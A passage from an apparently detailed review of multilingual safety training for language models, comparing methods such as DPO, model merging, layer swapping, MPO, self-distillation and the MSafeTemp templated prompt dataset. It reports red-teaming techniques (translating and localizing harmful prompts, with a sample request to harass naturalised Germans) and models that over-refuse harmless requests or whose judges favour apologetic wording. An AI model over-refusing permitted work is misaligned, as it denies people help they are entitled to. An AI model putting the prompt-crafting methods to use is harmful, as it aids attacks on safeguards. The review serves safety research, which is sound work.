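Training on examples of either kind of harm also reduced the other. Surprisingly, with DPO, local examples alone reduced global harm more than global examples alone or both kinds together. Peppin and colleagues describe this as a sign of "shared learning" between the two categories.

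Shared learning would explain why local examples help with global harm, but not why adding global examples to them makes the model worse at refusing global harms. The difference could be partly due to chance, because the researchers report no repeated training runs. However, local-only training also did better on global harm with SFT, though by a smaller margin, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

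Another possibility is that local examples made the model refuse more requests of every kind. Many of them mention ethnic groups, religions or the police, and not all are clearly harmful. One French example asks for ideas to expose the incompetence of the French police and get their funding cut, which a campaigner might ask for. A model that learns to refuse this may start to refuse requests on any sensitive subject, which would lower its harmful rate. The Prism has no over-refusal test to check for this. The win rates suggest that the main models still answer everyday questions, but such questions rarely resemble harmful ones, and the reported win rates are for models trained on both kinds of harm.

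Local harm was also somewhat harder to reduce. DPO training with both kinds of example reduced it by 59.7%, compared with 64.3% for global harm. The researchers suggest that the training data contained more global harm, which is odd because they chose equal numbers of global and local seeds. They also suggest that GPT-4 may be a poor judge of culturally specific harm, and their human ratings give this some support.

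### GPT-4's two roles

GPT-4 chose the responses that the models learned from and then judged the results. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that this kind of evaluation risks circularity, where any bias in the judge gets trained into the model and then rewarded. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found such a bias in GPT-4 Turbo. They added an apology to the beginning of responses and asked 11 model judges to compare each altered response with its original. The harmful content was still there, so the right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic version as safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant cite the Prism, which Goldfarb-Tarrant co-authored, as an example of work that defaults to the most capable model as judge.

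To check GPT-4's labels, Aakanksha and colleagues had native speakers rate a sample of responses in all six languages.

| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 (%) | Harmful according to people (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.8 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
| SFT | 11.2 | 25.6 | 81.8 |
| DPO without SFT | 22.3 | 38.3 | 75.3 |
| DPO after SFT | 14.4 | 30.5 | 79.7 |

Human raters judged roughly twice as many responses harmful as GPT-4 did, but they ranked the models in the same order. The matching order is good evidence that the training worked, but the ratings are much weaker evidence of how safe the models became. By the human ratings, the model trained with DPO after SFT still gave a harmful response about 30% of the time, the same rate GPT-4 had found for the untrained model. The human figures may be somewhat too high, since the raters had to judge the prompt and the response together,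 and the prompts were harmful by design.

The researchers call the agreement high. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) shows that raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. It tested whether six model judges gave the same verdict on a response in six languages. One judge's verdicts on cultural sensitivity matched 96% of the time, but its score corrected for chance was only 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a similar correction (Cohen's kappa), the Prism's agreement is roughly 0.37 for the base model and 0.41 to 0.44 for the trained ones. For comparison, *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, reports about 0.64 between its GPT-4o judge and bilingual raters.

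In most of the disagreements, people also rated a response harmful when GPT-4 did not. If GPT-4's rates in the table hold for the responses that people rated, it flagged about 48% of the harmful responses from the base model, 40% of those from DPO after SFT and 36% of those from SFT. So it missed a larger share of the harm after training, which makes the improvement look bigger than it was. In the human ratings, SFT cut harm by 55% and DPO after SFT by 46%, compared with 64% and 53% in GPT-4's ratings of the same kind of sample. A preference for apologetic wording could produce this pattern, but the harm that remained after training may also have been subtler.

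Language may also have played a part. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the GPT-4o judge labelled 49.3% of one set of responses harmful in their original language and 58.7% after machine translation into English. In a second set, the share rose only from 48.7% to 51.3%. Using several judges would have helped expose such effects, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) finds that multilingual research commonly relies on a single judge.

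### Test prompts and the conference version

Aakanksha and colleagues presented a revised version of the Prism at EMNLP, a major language-technology conference, in November 2024. The main figures are the same. The researchers no longer list the 77.8% result among their key findings, though it remains in the table, and they dropped the sentence about local harm rising in French.

Neither version reports excluding the seed prompts from the main tests. They describe only the human-rated sample as held out from training. The 600 seeds make up about 11% of the native speakers' prompts in the six languages, so the model may have trained on rephrasings of some test prompts. Even if training had eliminated all harm on those prompts, leaving them out would lower the overall reduction by only about five percentage points. The problem is worse for local harm in Arabic, where the 50 local seeds are 29%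 of the local prompts.

A bigger limitation is that every test prompt came from the same group of annotators and the same nine categories as the seed prompts. The results show that a model can learn to handle more prompts of the kind it trained on, but not how it would respond to a request for help with fraud or to someone trying to get around its refusals.

Both versions also break the results down by language, and this breakdown is the best evidence for collecting local examples. Training on global examples alone cut local harm in French by only 6.3%, and adding local examples increased the reduction to 44.6%. The caption doesn't identify the training method or mixture, and the French result is hard to reconcile with the earlier rise in French local harm. But adding local examples also increased the reduction in the other five languages, by 3 to 13 percentage points.

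## Later training experiments and their costs

The Prism reported win rates for only one of its data mixtures, so it couldn't show how much the safety examples had reduced usefulness. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) provided this comparison for the same base model and six languages. With SFT, general-purpose examples alone gave a win rate of 70.0%, compared with 67.4% for the mixture with 15% safety examples. After DPO, the two were almost level. The safety examples therefore reduced usefulness only slightly, but they did not cause the models' gains in usefulness. General-purpose examples alone also cut harmful responses by 41.4%, nearly three-quarters of the mixture's reduction with SFT.

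Researchers have since tried combining separately trained models, changing the training objective and generating far more data.

### Combining trained models

The main proposal in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* is to train two models from the same starting point, one on general-purpose examples and one on safety examples, and then merge them. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the simplest merge is a weighted average of the two lists:

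$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{general}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{safety}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the general model's share. SLERP blends the two models along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES discards small changes, and where the models changed a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. DARE-TIES drops some changes at random before doing the same. The table shows results for models trained with DPO, measured against the base model.

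| Model | Reduction in harmful responses (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose examples only | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| 15% safety mixture | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety examples only | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Linear merge | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 55.9 | 78.5 |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging models works better than mixing training data and that SLERP offers the best balance. Their conclusion holds against the 15% mixture, but the model trained only on safety examples also beat that mixture on both measures, and it reduced harm more than any merged model did. SLERP's win rate was 3 points higher than the safety-only model's, but its harm reduction was about 10 points lower. It is odd that a model trained only on responses to harmful prompts should do so well on ordinary ones, which is a reason not to treat win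 rates judged by GPT-4 as a measure of general ability.

They also merged by language, training a separate model on the 15% mixture in each language and then combining the models. Compared with training on all the languages at once, this improved general performance by up to 3.8% and reduced harm by up to 6.6%. In principle, a developer could add a language this way by training one more model, although none of the six languages tested is low-resource.

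Teaching a model a language can make it less safe, a different problem that Shin and Hwang (2026) addressed with a related technique in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. On MultiJail prompts in those languages, Llama's average unsafe rate rose from 46.0% to 53.9%. Qwen's rose from 41.4% to 51.9%, mostly because its Korean rate rose from 10.7% to 44.6%. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a similar result, in which other researchers weakened a model's safety by fine-tuning it on entirely harmless data in new languages.

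To repair the damage without more training, Shin and Hwang transplanted layers into the language-tuned model from an English model that they had fine-tuned on about 2,000 safety examples. (A layer is one of the stages through which a model processes text.) For each layer, they measured how much the safety and language fine-tuning runs had each changed the weights, as a share of all the changes in that run. They used the version from the model with the clearly larger share, and averaged the two when the shares were close.

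The swap lowered the average unsafe rate to 31.4% for Llama and 38.1% for Qwen, while scores on knowledge, reading and mathematics stayed close to those of the language-trained models. Those three tests would not detect over-refusal. On Llama, the English safety model had a lower unsafe rate without any swap, 24.2%, so the reason to swap layers is to keep the language training rather than to get the safest model.

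The same safety examples worked very differently in Qwen. They cut its unsafe rate in English from 21.9% to 1.9% but left the average in the other four languages at 41.3%. In Swahili, the swapped Qwen model was no safer than the original.

### Changing the training objective

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to rely less on translated examples by using the model's own behaviour in English as the target. Their method, multilingual reward-gap optimization, starts from a measure of how strongly a model prefers a safe response $y_+$ to an unsafe one $y_-$:

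$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_+|}\log \pi(y_+\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_-|}\log \pi(y_-\mid x)$$

Dividing by the length of each response matters because a longer text is less probable just from having more tokens (words or pieces of words), and harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the safe response was about 4.9 times as likely as one of the unsafe response. In Bengali the gap was 0.04, so the two were almost equally likely. On the same 100 questions, the model gave unsafe responses to 9% in English and 55% in Bengali.

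MPO trains the model to close the difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\beta\,\text{RG}_{\text{target}} - \text{RG}_{\text{English}}\right)^2 + \lVert h - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Widening the gap always lowers DPO's loss, whereas MPO stops widening it once the two gaps match. The second term penalises changes in $h$, the model's internal representation of the English prompt, to preserve the model's existing English abilities.

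Zhao and colleagues translated 100 English preference pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, for 700 pairs in all. Training with MPO lowered Llama's average unsafe rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO on the same data lowered it to 14.7%. The difference was largest in Swahili, where the rate fell from 37.8% to 10.8% with MPO but only to 37.1% with DPO. MPO did little harm to general ability, as average scores in the six target languages fell by 0.7 points on a knowledge test and rose by 4.5 on mathematics. Without the division by length, however, training raised the unsafe rate to 45.1%.

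A later test casts doubt on the size of the gain. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, researchers at ETH Zurich ran the published MPO version of Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail with their own judge. It gave unsafe responses to 3.9% of the non-English prompts, compared with 3.3% for the unmodified Llama. The two papers' results most likely differ because they scored replies differently. Zhao and colleagues counted any reply other than a meaningful refusal as unsafe, even an irrelevant one, while the ETH researchers counted only replies that complied with the request. If so, MPO mostly taught Llama to refuse clearly where it had previously given irrelevant replies, which is an improvement but not the same as preventing harm.

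*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of one model and no example responses. The "student" receives only a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The "teacher" also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher, which stays frozen. Tokens get more weight when the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs, which tends to emphasise the words that make up a refusal. In effect, this trains the model to behave as ChatGPT did with Wang and colleagues' think-in-English prompt.

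The training prompts were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests covered those and six other languages. Improving safety in a language outside the training set can be hard. In Swahili, for example, Qwen3 8B started with an unsafe rate of 94.9%, and neither SFT nor DPO brought it below 94%. Qin and colleagues report that self-distillation was safer overall than the existing methods, including in languages absent from training, and that it preserved general ability.

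The 94.9% figure is also uncertain, because when Shin and Hwang tested the same model on MultiJail in Swahili, their two judges put the unsafe rate at 72.9% and 27.2%. In Korean, the three corresponding figures all lie between 10% and 14%. The Swahili figures probably differ because the judges treat garbled text differently, so a large "safety" gain in Swahili may partly be a gain in coherence.

MPO and self-distillation both copy behaviour from the language in which the model is supposedly safest. That is usually English, but Zhang and colleagues found many models that do worse in English, and in the bilingual model Qwen2.5, Zhao and colleagues got better results with Chinese as the target. Imitating a flawed teacher model can also make a model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini.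 This training raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 points, until the researchers filtered out the teacher's ambiguous refusals.

### MSafeTemp's templates

The ETH Zurich researchers changed the data instead. With their dataset, MSafeTemp (October 2026), they tried to get culturally specific prompts like the Prism's without having native speakers write them. A language model could translate and adapt harmful English prompts, but well-aligned models often refuse.

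MSafeTemp avoids this by removing the harmful parts first. A model finds the few words that make a prompt harmful and replaces them with labelled blanks. A request for a message urging students to bully a classmate becomes a request for a message urging some group to join in some harmful activity against some victim. The model can translate this template without handling anything dangerous, and then fill the blanks in three ways:

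- Translated prompts get generic harmful fillings. In a German example, football fans are urged to harass a referee.
- Localized prompts get fillings from a "cultural card", a model-written list of local groups, events, institutions and charged terms. In the same example, the far-right Identitarian Movement is urged to harass *Passdeutsche*, an insult for naturalised Germans.
- Harmless prompts get innocent fillings, so that they look like the harmful ones but deserve an answer.

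The smaller Olmo-3-7B refused all five generic versions of the German request and complied with the localized one.

The test set expands 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, into about 216,000 prompts in 60 languages. The training track expands 2,500 prompts from another English collection, WildGuardMix, into 1.8 million in 44 languages, with a fifth of the originals held back for testing. The prompts are less varied than these totals suggest, because each derives from one of 2,700 English originals. A local insult can fill a blank in a template, but the templates don't cover kinds of harm that are missing from the English prompts, such as the *jeonse* fraud in Choi and colleagues' benchmark.

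Safety specialists checked only a small sample of the prompts, making 600 judgments in 11 languages. They rated the prompts as natural (4.43 out of 5) and accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They called 19% of the harmless labels wrong and were unsure about or skipped the rest. Some refusals that count as over-refusal are therefore probably justified. Ten of the 11 languages are European and the other is Chinese, so nobody in this study checked the prompts in Swahili, Yoruba or Bengali.

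### Open models on MSafeTemp

The table gives results on the HarmBench prompts, in per cent. Unsafe rates cover the original English requests and the translated and localized versions.

| Model | English | Translated | Localized | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
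| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Olmo would look perfectly safe if tested only in English, but its unsafe rate in translation ranges from 2.4% in French to 25.8% in Albanian. Llama, by contrast, does worst in English. GPT-OSS is safe partly because it refuses nearly a third of harmless requests. Qwen3.5 comes closest to refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones, though its over-refusal rate reached 17.0% on the WildGuardMix prompts.

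Localized prompts were usually less effective than translated ones. When the researchers kept the template's wording fixed and changed only the fillings, local and generic versions succeeded about equally often, at 13.1% and 11.2% respectively for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus and 13.3% and 14.0% for Olmo. This agrees with Oppong and colleagues, who found that localization mattered much less than translation.

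*How I Aligned Your Model* argues that local fillings are still valuable because they expose different failures. Of the requests that broke a model with either a local or a generic filling, fewer than half broke it with both, and local fillings accounted for about 45% of the failures found with only one kind. But interchangeable fillings would produce roughly the same result if each request had some chance of succeeding. Even among generic fillings, one version of a template often succeeds where another fails. To show that local fillings expose different failures, the researchers would also need to compare two separate sets of generic fillings.

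### Results and costs of training on MSafeTemp

The researchers fine-tuned several small open models on a mix of general instruction data (73.5%), refusals of the harmful prompts and answers to the harmless ones. They then ran DPO on pairs of the models' own responses, with refusals preferred for harmful prompts and helpful answers for harmless ones. All figures in the table are percentages. Unsafe rates and over-refusal are averages across languages, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics in English.

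| Model | Unsafe, HarmBench | Unsafe, Aya prompts | Over-refusal | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 83.0 |
| + SFT | 4.3 | 2.6 | 28.4 | 75.6 |
| + SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 0.5 | 19.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 84.0 |
| + SFT | 1.7 | 0.6 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| + SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 68.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 0.7 | 10.3 | 63.3 |
| + SFT | 3.0 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.3 |
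| + SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 | 0.5 | 23.2 | 80.2 |
| + SFT | 3.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 72.8 |
| + SFT and DPO | 1.3 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 72.4 |

SFT produced most of the safety gains in the three models that had much room to improve. It also raised over-refusal in all three. DPO then reversed nearly all of that increase in Llama and brought over-refusal in Apertus-8B below its level before SFT. The make-up of the DPO data helps explain this. After SFT, the models rarely complied with harmful prompts, so there were few unsafe responses to build preference pairs from, and 91% of the pairs for Apertus-8B taught it to answer harmless requests.

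In Olmo, DPO removed only about a third of the increase in over-refusal. All of the extra refusals were in languages other than English, and the English over-refusal rate stayed at about 10% throughout. In Swahili, Olmo's unsafe rate on translated prompts fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Much of the safety gain evidently comes from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

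Every model's math score also fell, by amounts ranging from 6.8 points for Olmo to 15.5 for Llama. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data and heavy-handed SFT caused the drop, rather than the safety examples, and one comparison partly supports them. When they trained base models (before any instruction tuning) on the safety data alone, Olmo's score rose from 75.4 to 80.8 and Llama's barely changed, although Apertus-8B's fell by about 5 points. A developer with a better mixture of general instruction data might therefore avoid some of the loss.

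The safety gains also appeared when two judges from another model family scored a sample of 5,000 responses from Llama and Apertus-8B. This check mattered because closely related GPT-OSS models had labelled the DPO responses and scored the results. In the same check, most of the over-refusal added by SFT appeared to be partial or hedged answers rather than flat refusals, but the sample didn't include Olmo, where over-refusal was worst.

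Training also helped in 16 languages that were absent from the training data. Llama's average unsafe rate in these languages fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, about the same as in the languages it had trained on. This is much better than the result Shen and colleagues got from translated safety data in Llama 2, which suggests that the barrier they found was partly due to that model or the small size of their experiment. Transfer was weaker in some African languages. In Zulu, Apertus-8B's unsafe rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%.

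Olmo's unsafe rate on prompts translated into Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, a stranger result because Amharic was one of the training languages. Its ability in Amharic may have improved more than its ability to identify prompts it should refuse.

The Aya prompts from the Prism would have revealed little of this. Before the extra training, the four models gave unsafe responses to only 0.5% to 2.1% of them, compared with 2.3% to 21.5% of the HarmBench prompts. Different judges scored the two tests, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but three of the four are within 0.3 percentage points of each other on the Aya prompts. Models with no instruction tuning still stand out on these prompts. The Llama base model, for example, gave unsafe responses to 19.8% of them. The prompts date from 2024 and may now be too easy to show which instruction-tuned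 models are safer.
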